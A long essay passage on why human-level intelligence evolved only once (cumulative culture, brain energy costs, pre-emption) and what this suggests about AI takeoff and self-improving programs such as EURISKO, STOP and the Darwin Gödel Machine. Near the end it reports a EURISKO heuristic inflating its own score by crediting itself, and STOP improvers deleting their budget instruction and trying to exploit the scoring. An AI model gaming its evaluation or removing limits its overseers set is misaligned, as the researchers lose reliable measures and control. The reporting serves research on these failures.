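Someone also has to change the method, on purpose or by mistake. Many changes make it worse, so learners have to favour the better versions, for example by copying whoever gets the best results. Derex explains in *Cumulative Culture* (2026) that this process can improve a technique even when nobody understands why it works. In an experiment he and colleagues published in 2019, people took turns adjusting the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster, and each saw the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster, but the participants' understanding of them didn't improve.

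Chimpanzees seem reluctant to switch to better methods. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers taught chimpanzees a slow way to get a food token out of a box, then let them watch another chimpanzee use a faster one. Only a small minority switched before the researchers made the old method much less efficient, but most did afterward. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) found that most children aged three to five switched to the better method.

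A small model shows how much depends on accurate copying. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *f* of the skill it inherits and adds a fixed amount *a* of its own:

new skill = *f* × old skill + *a*.

Skill levels off at *a*/(1 − *f*), where losses equal additions. In the table, *a* is 1 and the population starts with no skill.

| Fraction kept (*f*) | Skill after 1 generation | After 10 generations | Ceiling |
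|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 8.0 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 9.6 | 100 |

Raising *f* from 0.5 to 0.95 lifts the ceiling tenfold, from 2 to 20, without anyone becoming more inventive. If *f* stayed at 0.5, each generation would have to invent ten times as much to reach the same ceiling. Someone who saw only the final levels might well conclude that one population was ten times cleverer than the other.

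The fraction kept also depends on the population's size and how isolated it is. In a small or isolated group, the best toolmaker may die before anyone else has mastered the craft. Derex mentions Tasmania, where people lost some of their complex tools, possibly because of changes in the population.

### Why accurate copying rarely evolves

After one generation, skill is the same in every row of the table because there was no earlier skill to keep. Boyd and Richerson think this is why cumulative culture is rare even though social learning is common. They cite a review with 97 examples of animals learning feeding habits from one another, including baboons, sparrows, lizards and fish. But almost all socially learned behaviour in animals is something an individual could have learned alone.

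In one of their models, an animal that tries alone has a certain chance of learning a useful skill. A copier first watches a member of the previous generation and tries alone only if that animal lacks the skill. Occasionally the environment changes and the old skill becomes useless.

Suppose an animal has a 5% chance of learning a skill alone, and the environment changes in 1% of generations. When copiers are rare, the animal a copier watches has a 5% chance of having the skill. When everyone copies, the skill spreads over many generations until, on average, 84% of the population has it. The calculation is the same as in the retention model, with *a* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

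The ability to copy carries a burden, such as the energy that extra brain tissue uses. If copying a skill takes as much effort as learning it alone, the ability can spread when rare only if this burden is less than 4.7% of the skill's benefit. Once everyone has the ability, it can persist even if the burden is as high as 79% of that benefit. Boyd and Richerson call this barrier an "adaptive valley". They found a similar barrier in a second model, where improvements can build up beyond what any individual could achieve.

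They suspect that the capacity for copying first evolved as a side effect of another ability. For example, our ancestors may have evolved an understanding of others' goals because it helped predict their behaviour, and later used it to understand what a toolmaker was doing. The argument depends on copying needing its own mental machinery, which takes substantial resources to build and run. If ordinary learning is enough, the first steps towards copying would have carried little disadvantage, and something else must explain why cumulative culture is rare.

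### Testing children and apes

In 2007, Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*). The physical tests included finding hidden rewards and comparing quantities, and the social tests included copying a solution and following someone's gaze. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, but on the social trials the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. The researchers concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, rather than just more general intelligence.

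The tests may not measure general intelligence well, though. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons scored largely the same as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If the tests can't distinguish a macaque from a chimpanzee, they could also miss differences in physical reasoning between a chimpanzee and a child.

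The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so the study compared fairly mature apes with toddlers. Older children might do much better on the physical tests, but they would have had more help from their culture. The children may have had a further advantage on the social tests because the experimenters were human.

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested whether groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could build up a solution in steps. They made a three-stage puzzle box. Sliding a door gave a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best one. The rewards were stickers for the children and carrot, apple and grapes for the chimpanzees and monkeys.

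After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached stage 3 and four others had reached stage 2. Trained demonstrators in other groups made little difference. After 53 hours, only two capuchins had reached stage 2. Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached stage 3 within two and a half hours. The children gave each other instructions such as "push that button there" 23 times and gave away 215 rewards, but the researchers saw no teaching or gifts among the chimpanzees or capuchins.

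| Highest stage reached | Children | Received teaching | Mostly copied others | Received gifts | Had none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Dean and colleagues found no sign that theft or bullying had held the animals back, and concluded that cumulative culture needs a combination of teaching, imitation and generosity. But all 15 successful children came from five of the eight groups. That pattern could arise if one clever child in each of those groups solved the box and then taught the others, even if some of the others could have solved it alone.

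A later study that Dean also worked on, *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, found that children could reach the final stage without social support. So the box doesn't show that children can learn from others what they couldn't invent themselves. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner asks whether the children would have been as easy-going if they were working for candy. She also thinks the results don't prove that chimpanzees lack cumulative culture, since they can imitate and behave generously in other settings.

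### Animals that copied what they couldn't invent

Some researchers have argued that apes learn from each other only what each could have invented alone. Two experiments published in 2024 challenged this, one with bumblebees and one with chimpanzees.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one to reach sugar water. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for 12 days and a third for 24, and no bee opened one. This is a long time for bumblebees, which in one study foraged for about eight days on average. To train demonstrators, the researchers had to temporarily add a reward under the blue tab. Other bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator, and 5 of 15 learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first step.

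All five successful bees had watched demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes learned the task. The successful bees may have learned by following so close behind the demonstrator that they made nearly the same movement. If so, learning something too hard to invent doesn't always require resource-intensive brain machinery, which weakens one assumption behind Boyd and Richerson's valley.

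Chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia could get peanuts from machines in their enclosures by fetching a wooden ball, pulling out a drawer, holding it open while they put the ball in, and letting it close. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months, with about 75 balls lying around each machine. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups. Over the next two months, 14 others learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successes.

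The order in which the chimpanzees learned fits social learning much better than independent discovery, but the data can't show exactly what they learned from others. Watching may have taught them the sequence, or it may mainly have drawn their attention to the ball and the drawer, leaving them to work out the rest.

Both experiments show that some animals can copy skills they are very unlikely to invent, so this ability alone can't be what makes human culture special. Neither shows knowledge accumulating, because people invented the tasks and taught the first animals to do them, and nobody tested whether later learners would improve the method.

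There is some evidence that other species also improve on what they learn from one another. Bridges and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of homing pigeons found better routes when researchers kept replacing one member of the pair with a newcomer. A single pigeon could in principle have found the final route, though, but no one could learn to split the atom without help from earlier generations.

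### Culture that doesn't stop

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that animal cultures can accumulate changes and pass them on accurately. They find that this can happen even without learning. For example, a young leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and over millions of years the fungus in these colonies has become genetically different from its wild relatives. They argue that all these systems eventually reach limits, while human culture can keep accumulating changes.

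The anthropologist Eli Elster writes in The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* that chimpanzees that crack nuts with stones might gradually learn which stones work best, but they can only hit so hard with a stone in the hand. People got past that limit by adding a handle. They could then use handles for many other tasks, including cutting, throwing and painting.

To represent this in the retention model, suppose each generation adds 1 unit plus a fraction *g* of the skill it already has, because existing tools and ideas help people find new ones. The ceiling is now 1/(1 − *f* − *g*), and it disappears once *f* + *g* reaches 1. If people keep 95% of what they inherit, *g* only has to reach 0.05 for skill to grow without limit, compared with 0.5 if they keep half. So accurate copying still matters a great deal, even if it isn't unique to humans.

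Morgan attributes the open-endedness of human culture to how people think about what they are doing. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), he gives the example of making breakfast for his sons, which involves getting out the equipment, measuring the ingredients, cooking and serving. Each is a subgoal with its own steps, and they all have to happen in the right order. He suggests that other animals may not be able to imagine long sequences or subgoals, which would limit the behaviour they can pass on.

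If this is right, the cultural explanation depends on one of the already proposed differences between individual brains, such as greater capacity or a better memory for order. It is also hard to test because, as Elster acknowledges, nobody yet knows how to measure open-endedness or whether human culture has limits of its own. Our ancestors made much the same kind of stone hand axe for more than a million years, so if their culture was open-ended, that wasn't apparent for most of its history.

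### What one brain can do alone

People had brains like ours for well over 100,000 years before anyone invented writing. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that, until recently, human artefacts weren't obviously more complex than things made by animals with limited mental abilities and no cultural learning. Artefacts have since become more complex far too quickly for evolution to have redesigned the brain. People with the same kind of brain can make a hand axe or a computer, depending on what they have learned from others, so an unaided human brain is a poor measure of what intelligence can do.

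Evolution never produced a brain that could invent modern science from scratch, so AI developers don't have to build one either. They may need only a system that learns well from existing knowledge and occasionally adds something useful. But the system also needs access to that knowledge. Without it, even a system with plenty of memory, learning, generalisation, world-modelling and search would have to rediscover arithmetic before it could design a computer chip. Access to accumulated knowledge may therefore be a separate prerequisite for self-improvement, which today's language models largely meet by training on human text.

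Software also has an advantage in keeping what it learns, because computers can copy files exactly. For stored results, *f* can therefore be close to 1. If *f* is exactly 1 and each round adds a fixed amount, skill grows without limit, but at a constant rate. Exact copying also preserves mistakes, so a system working beyond existing human knowledge needs a reliable way to tell which of its changes are worth keeping.

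## Could human-level intelligence be easy to build and still have evolved only once?

Greater capacity, a new mechanism and cumulative culture are possible explanations of what humans gained, but they leave open why no other lineage gained it too. The reason may have little to do with how hard intelligence is to design. For example, wheels are easy to make, but no animal moves on them. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, one of them in a molecule that helps power cells. An engineer can plan a whole wheel, but evolution would have to reach it through partial wheels that are no use to an animal.

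Intelligence may have been rare because it required too many resources, because few animals could use it, or because the first species to evolve it prevented others from doing so.

### What a large brain costs

The brain is about 2% of an adult's weight but uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, or about 20 watts. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that this share peaks at around age five, at about 43% of all the energy a child uses. The rest of the body grows unusually slowly at that age, which probably leaves more energy for the brain.

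Growing up slowly also has disadvantages. Chimpanzees find most of their own food soon after weaning, but children in hunter-gatherer societies eat more than they bring home until their late teens. Women in these societies usually have their first child at 19 or 20, compared with about 14 for chimpanzees. Each extra year of childhood is another year in which someone can die of disease or an accident before having children.

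Such drawbacks can stall evolution even when intelligence is useful. In a standard approximation that Yudkowsky uses, a new mutation that gives its carriers a small advantage *s* has a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With half a million animals and an advantage of 3%, the chance is 6% and the time is about 875 generations. If the mutation enlarges the brain, and the extra food and slower growth cancel nine tenths of the benefit, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. A lineage that needs a long series of such mutations may never acquire them all.

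AI developers have to pay for electricity too, but they can buy far more energy than an animal can get from food. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million human brains. An unfinished AI system also doesn't have to feed itself or raise young while its designers work on it.

### Did cooking pay for the brain?

If energy was the obstacle, our ancestors must have overcome it. The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks they did this by cooking. Heat softens food and makes more of its energy available, so a species that cooks can manage with smaller teeth and a smaller gut. *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago, had smaller teeth than earlier hominins (species on our side of the split from chimpanzees), and Wrangham takes this as a sign that it cooked.

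In 2012, Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated that a brain needs about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, or about 516 for the 86 billion in a human brain. They calculated that a human eating a great ape's raw diet would have to spend more than nine hours a day feeding. A German survey from 1999 suggests that raw food is a poor diet even for people who can shop at supermarkets. About 30% of the women under 45 in the survey, all of whom ate mostly raw food, had irregular periods or none.

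Critics mainly dispute the date. The earliest widely accepted traces of fire in a human shelter, from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, are about a million years old, and good evidence of regular fire use starts only around 400,000 years ago. By the time of the Wonderwerk fires, the brain of *Homo erectus* was already about twice the size of an ape's. People may have cooked much earlier, since small fires rarely leave traces that last that long, but nobody has shown that they did.

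There are also other ways to get more from food. Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman found in 2016 that slicing meat and pounding roots with stone tools would have greatly reduced the work of chewing, which could explain the smaller teeth. That year, Alianda Cornélio and colleagues argued that the number of neurons a hominin could support depended much more on how efficiently it found food than on its body size. In their experiment, mice got no more energy from cooked meat than from raw. Rachel Carmody and colleagues had found five years earlier that mice did get more energy from cooked meat, so the experimental evidence is mixed.

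Our ancestors did find more energy somehow. Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported in 2016 that people use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees, after adjusting for body size. Our additional neurons need about 350 kilocalories a day, by the 2012 estimate. Cooking probably came too late to start the brain's growth, though it may have helped later.

Fossils suggest that large brains were an advantage in some places but not in others. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island until at least 60,000 years ago, made stone tools even though its brain was less than a third the size of ours. If it descended from *Homo erectus*, as some researchers think, its brain shrank, perhaps because food on the island was scarce. About 300,000 years ago in southern Africa, *Homo naledi* still had a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, when other hominins had brains more than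 twice as large.

### Who can use more intelligence?

For evolution to favor better thinking, it also has to help an animal have more offspring. Most octopuses live for only a year or two, largely alone, and die soon after breeding. They would die before they could make use of a skill that took two years to learn, and they can't teach skills to their young. Dolphins live for decades in groups, but they have no hands and can't light a fire underwater. Some of their ancestors had unusually large brains about 15 million years ago, but the lineage never developed technology.

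But some animals have a suitable body and way of life and still didn't evolve human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that most of the cleverest species can manipulate objects, with whales and dolphins as the possible exception. Chimpanzees have hands and elephants have trunks, and both live long lives in complex groups. In our own line, free hands didn't quickly lead to a large brain either. Footprints in Tanzania show that hominins walked upright about 3.7 million years ago, but their brains stayed close to ape size for more than a million years after that.

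Human-level intelligence may have evolved only once because it required a rare combination of conditions. Suppose a lineage needs free hands, a long life, a rich diet and a group to learn from, and one lineage in ten meets each condition, independently of the others. Then only one in 10,000 meets all four, and intelligence would be very rare even if a suitable brain were easy to evolve. None of these conditions is much of a problem for an engineer. A program that works on other programs doesn't need hands, for example, and its developers can keep it running for as long as they like.

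### Pre-emption

Even if several lineages were evolving towards human-level intelligence, the first to reach it might have stopped the others. Humans have caused mass extinctions and occupied the niche of dominant tool-user. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if the first intelligent species usually does this, most civilisations will find no equally intelligent species on their planet, even if such species would otherwise have evolved easily.

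If the first species to reach human-level intelligence soon takes over the world, our being alone is only weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve. Suppose ten lineages could each reach human level, with an average wait of 100 million years per lineage. The first would get there after 10 million years on average, and the second about 11 million years later. If the first species took over the world within 100,000 years, the chance of a second appearing in time would be about 0.9%. Even if the average wait per lineage were only 10 million years, the chance would be about 9%.

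The fossil record supports pre-emption better than living species alone would suggest. About 100,000 years ago, our ancestors shared the planet with Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate and small populations each contributed, and modern humans partly absorbed the Neanderthals by interbreeding.

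Some of the growth in brain size also happened separately in Neanderthals and in our own line. Early Neanderthals from the Spanish site of Sima de los Huesos, about 430,000 years old, had brains averaging roughly 1,230 cubic centimetres. Later Neanderthals averaged over 1,400, and our line had a similar increase after the two split. But their common ancestor already had a large brain, so Neanderthals are evidence that the last part of the path was fairly easy, but not evidence about the earlier part, from an ape to that ancestor.

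Pre-emption also can't explain why human-level intelligence didn't evolve during the hundreds of millions of years before hominins existed, when no intelligent species was there to stop dinosaurs or early elephants from evolving it. The explanation for that period has to be that intelligence had too many drawbacks, wasn't useful enough, or was hard to evolve.

### What each explanation means for an engineer

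An engineer can choose what to select for and supply the energy. The table compares what the explanations for human uniqueness would mean for an engineer.

| Explanation | Why only humans? | What it implies for an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely hard step | One lineage had extraordinary luck | A serious obstacle, unless engineers can copy the result from brains or human text |
| Greater capacity | No other species had as many suitable neurons | Add memory and computing power |
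| A new mechanism | Other lineages lack it | Little trouble if engineers know the mechanism; possibly a long delay if they don't |
| Cumulative culture | Accurate copying doesn't pay while it is rare | Provide human knowledge and a way to test additions to it |
| Cost | Small gains didn't repay the food and slow growth | Pay for the energy, and support designs that aren't yet useful |
| Usefulness | Few bodies and ways of life rewarded more intelligence | Reward intelligence directly and provide tools |
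| Pre-emption | The first species removed or blocked its rivals | No technical obstacle |

Several of these explanations may be true together. If human-level intelligence evolved only once because it takes too many resources, is seldom useful enough, or because the first species to evolve it prevented others from doing so, then its rarity is not a reason to think it is hard to build. But these explanations aren't evidence that it is easy, either. If natural selection seldom favoured greater intelligence, we don't know how often human-level intelligence would have evolved if selection had favoured it more.

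### Do small changes bring large gains?

The gap between apes and humans has become a standard example in arguments about how suddenly AI could improve. Yudkowsky emphasises how little changed. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are about three times as heavy (he gives a factor of four). The two species shared an ancestor only a few hundred thousand generations ago, yet humans have landed on the Moon. He concludes that modest improvements in the brain's design, or its "algorithms", brought very large gains in ability. He argues that size alone can't explain these gains, because strong selection can enlarge an organ quickly, and humans would have evolved much sooner if an early hominin had needed only a bigger brain.

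Yudkowsky finds further support in the fact that brains grew. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking brought little benefit, selection would keep the energy saving, and brains would shrink over time. Since brains grew instead, he infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable. This is similar to what economists call the Jevons paradox, in which people may respond to more efficient lighting by using so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

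Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which weakens both arguments. Brains may have grown slowly because food was scarce, rather than because better algorithms took time to evolve. And if meat or cooking made energy easier to get, brains could have grown without any change in their algorithms. But another of Yudkowsky's conclusions still holds. Our ancestors did not need a hundredfold increase in brain size, so the human case counts against the idea that gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware.

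Yudkowsky also argues that if engineers took eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus*, it would be astonishing if they needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because most of the evolution that led to *Homo sapiens* happened before *Homo erectus*. He makes an exception for an AI that matches the performance of *Homo erectus* with a completely different design. Language models fit that exception. They write programs that no *Homo erectus* could have understood, but learn less from long experience than many animals do, so they have no clear place on the path from apes to humans.

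In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that a few simple changes might make a chimpanzee much better at inventing things, but he doesn't expect AI to make a similar jump. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture, so easy improvements in these abilities could go unmade for millions of years. Even among humans, much of the benefit of a new idea goes to the group, while selection acts mainly on individuals. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should make the easy improvements as they go. Christiano therefore expects somewhat worse versions of a powerful system to transform the world before the powerful one arrives.

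Selective breeding can change brain size quickly. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported in 2013 that after two generations of breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains, relative brain size differed by about 9% between the lines. Females with larger brains did better on a test of number learning. However, the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young, so selection in the wild might well have favored smaller brains.

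Christiano's argument assumes that AI developers get the abilities they select for. But evolution produced human brains that can do computer science without selecting for it. Yudkowsky finds this remarkable, since those brains were adapted mostly to modelling and outwitting other people. An AI system may likewise have abilities that its developers weren't training for or measuring, and these could appear suddenly.

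Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks whether developers will keep pursuing every simple change that makes AI more capable. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest they may, since OpenAI was already offering customers the two settings the official test had left out.

### Was culture a one-time gain?

Robin Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008 in an exchange later published as a book, thinks humans pulled ahead mainly through culture. In his view, their ability to share innovations mattered more than better individual brains. He counts four accelerations in the history of growth, which began with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Farming and industry are only about 10,000 and 200 years old, so they needed no new kind of brain. Extrapolating from this history, he expects another acceleration, after which the world economy would double every week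 to month. But he expects many participants to share in it rather than one AI project to leave everyone else behind.

If the decisive change was the start of cumulative culture, nobody can repeat it. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding 2020) describes the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans as a step from zero to one. On this view, AI can't be to us what we are to chimpanzees, because we already have language and accumulated knowledge.

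Yudkowsky replies that culture depends on individual ability. He thinks chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He also doubts that humans have had most of the benefit of sharing knowledge. The printing press brought enormous gains long after speech and writing, and people still can't copy a skill from one brain to another, which AI systems may be able to do, so we could be 1% of the way past the threshold rather than 99%.

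Quintin Pope explains in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that progress was bound to speed up sharply once culture let brains build on what earlier brains had learned. Each brain starts learning almost from scratch and goes through billions of small learning steps before it dies, while evolution takes a single step per generation. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Pope thinks AI training is different because developers don't delete everything a model has learned each time they improve the training method.

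His argument is convincing for weights, code and training data, which pass from one model to the next. It is weaker for experience, because a model still loses most of what it learns in deployment unless someone saves it. A good method of continual learning might therefore bring a smaller version of the same jump.

### Three routes to improvement

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, separate processes that the argument about apes tends to run together. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and their subject is how AI might go from human level to superintelligence. They compare three kinds of recursive self-improvement to the ways in which human abilities have grown:

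- Genetic improvement changes the design of the system. In humans this means DNA, and in AI it means code and computer hardware.
- Memetic improvement builds up reusable knowledge, such as proofs, tools and notes. AlphaZero improved in this way while its design stayed fixed.
- Cooperative improvement comes from division of labour. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm for his food, even with all the right books.

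Since *Homo sapiens* appeared, culture and cooperation have improved human abilities far more than genetic change, which is slow. Genewein and colleagues think design changes could matter much more for AI, because a system can edit its code quickly. Cooperation may matter less, because today's groups of AI agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions, so most of their advantage comes from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation.

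The memetic route may produce AI systems that use human culture very well but are poor at extending it into new areas. People developed ideas such as force and gravity by observing and testing the world over many generations, while language models absorb those ideas from text. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, but they regard it as an open question whether AI systems have this limit.

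### What the human case shows about a threshold

In human culture, a small difference in ability can have a huge effect over time. In the retention model, if a population keeps 95% of its skill each generation and gains another 4% from existing ideas, its skill levels off at 100. If it gains 5%, its skill grows without limit. Members of the two populations would seem almost equally clever, and their tools would seem about equally good for the first few generations. An AI system could cross a similar threshold without a striking change in its test scores.

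But we can't infer from the human case where that line is for software. Food, hands, group size and language changed along with the brain, and nobody can rerun hominin history with only one of them altered. Most of the brain's evolution also wasn't self-improvement, because, as Yudkowsky points out, natural selection did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations. An AI system, by contrast, can use each improvement to look for the next one.

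Each great speed-up in human progress came with many more people to have ideas and test them. We don't know whether a fixed population would have sped up too, so human progress isn't an example of self-sustaining acceleration either.

We can infer even less from the human case about how hard it is to make a first improvement. Natural selection improved brains for more than 500 million years without foresight or a world model, so a process can make useful changes to a mind without being as intelligent as a human, or even a worm.

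## What is the least a program needs in order to improve itself?

Natural selection improved brains by repeating a short cycle, and a program can improve itself the same way. In each cycle, a change is proposed, applied, tested, and then kept or discarded. In natural selection, the proposed change is a mutation, the embryo applies it as it grows, and the animal's life is the test.

Each step can be very simple. The program can propose changes at random, apply one by editing a number or a line of code, and keep it by saving a file. The test only has to favour better versions more often than worse ones.

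### A program that adjusts one number

In the 1960s and 1970s, the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg developed evolution strategies, which improve a design through random variation. Suppose a program has to set 100 dials and can measure only how far its settings are from the best ones. On each trial it nudges every dial by a random amount, and it keeps the new settings if they are closer to the best ones. One number, the step size, controls how big the nudges usually are. If the step size is too small, about half the trials succeed, but each success gains very little. If it is too large, almost every trial fails.

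Rechenberg calculated that, at the best step size, about 27% of trials succeed on one simplified problem and about 18% on another, so he suggested aiming for one success in five. To follow this one-fifth rule, the program can multiply the step size by 1.5 after each success and by 0.904 after each failure. One success and four failures then cancel out, because 1.5 × 0.904^4 is almost exactly 1. The steps grow if more than a fifth of trials succeed and shrink if fewer do.

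The standard approximation for a problem with many dials gives these results:

| Step size | Trials that succeed | Error removed per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too small | 50% | 0.005% |
| 10 times too small | 48% | 0.045% |
| Best possible | 27% | 0.20% |
| Set by the one-fifth rule | 20% | 0.19% |
| 10 times too large | Almost none | Almost none |

A program that starts with steps 100 times too small corrects them within several dozen trials and then improves nearly 40 times as fast. It has improved how it improves, although it stores only one number besides the dial settings. But after that, the error falls by about 0.19% per trial and the rate never increases. Even a perfect step size would raise that rate by only 8%.

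To speed up again, the program would have to change something else. A later method also learns which dials to move together. For 100 dials, it stores a number for each dial and each pair, 5,050 in all, and the gains stop once those numbers are well set. The program could then try to improve the one-fifth rule itself, but this takes many more trials. One trial is enough to judge a nudge, while comparing two rules might take 20 runs of 1,000 trials with each rule, or 40,000 trials in total.

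The first improvement took little work because Rechenberg had already decided which number should change and how to judge the change. An open-ended series of improvements needs a supply of new things to change, and the tests usually take more work as the changes become more fundamental.

The rule can also fail, because many failures don't always mean the steps are too big. On a problem shaped like a narrow ridge, most nudges fail because they point in the wrong direction. The program then keeps shrinking its steps and almost stops while still far from the best settings, and it has no world model that could reveal the mistake.

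### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, tried to let a program change far more of itself. His first program, AM, explored elementary mathematics in the 1970s with about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases of an interesting idea. It rediscovered prime numbers but then found less and less of interest. Lenat concluded that its heuristics suited the basic ideas AM started with but not the new ones it had reached.

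His next program, EURISKO, stored heuristics in the same form as any other concept, so heuristics could modify one another. Its best-known success was in a war game where players design a fleet on a fixed budget. EURISKO simulated battles between candidate fleets, while Lenat regularly checked the results and discarded bad ideas. The program won the American championship in 1981 and again in 1982 under changed rules, though Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit.

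One heuristic in Lenat's program EURISKO achieved a very high score by listing itself as one of the discoverers of valuable ideas. Heuristics could change almost any of EURISKO's code, including safeguards against this, so Lenat made a small part of the program impossible for them to change.

EURISKO never produced a lasting series of improvements. In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown explained that AM had done well because short programs in its language, Lisp, corresponded closely to mathematical ideas, so a small edit to a program often produced another meaningful idea. Heuristics were longer and more complicated, so small edits to them mostly produced nonsense. EURISKO partly avoided this problem by splitting each heuristic into many small parts, but people had to choose the parts. Lenat came to believe that the program also lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and he spent most of the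 rest of his career on Cyc, a project to write such knowledge down by hand.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would never accept a harmful change to itself. His Gödel machine starts with a complete description of its code, hardware, goal and assumptions about its environment. One part of the program searches for a proof that a particular rewrite will serve the goal better than continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine makes the change. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

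Nobody has a practical version. Checking possible proofs one by one is hopeless because the number of proofs, like the number of action sequences, grows exponentially with length. A better proof searcher could skip most of them, but it might still be unable to prove that a change helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a new testing tool might help a coding program in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on how its language model was trained. No proof can settle this unless the machine's assumptions already include the relevant facts about the model.

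A Gödel machine would discard most useful changes because it couldn't prove that they were useful. Later designs accept a change if it does well in experiments. This makes improvement possible, but some accepted changes will do harm.

### STOP: the same loop with different models

Language models made it much easier to propose good changes. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short "improver", a program that prompts a language model for better versions of some code, scores them and returns the best. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new version by how well it improved solutions to a test problem.

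In the main problem, a hidden rule labels each 10-bit string by whether certain bits contain an odd number of 1s. Some of the labels are wrong, and the solution has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, average performance on fresh examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement, but it fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

GPT-4's improvers used established search methods, including genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. One of them worked better than the original improver on five problems it had not been optimised for. On 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, it scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original. On an assignment problem the gain was much smaller, from 20.6% to 22.1%.

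Weaker models might make the improver worse because fewer of their proposals help. Suppose the test accepts 90% of helpful changes but also, through bad luck in the scoring, 5% of the others. If 20% of a model's proposals help, about 82% of accepted changes are real improvements. If only 1% help, about 15% of accepted changes are real improvements, and the rest are useless or harmful. With the same loop and test, the first program probably improves and the second may well get worse. Zelikman and colleagues didn't measure these rates, so this is only one possible explanation.

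Zelikman and colleagues also had trouble limiting the improver in STOP. When they wrote its budget into the prompt, later versions removed the instruction and tried to exploit the scoring, so the researchers moved the limits into the scoring function. They don't regard STOP as full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that edits its own code. Each round, it chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because it may lead to a better agent later.

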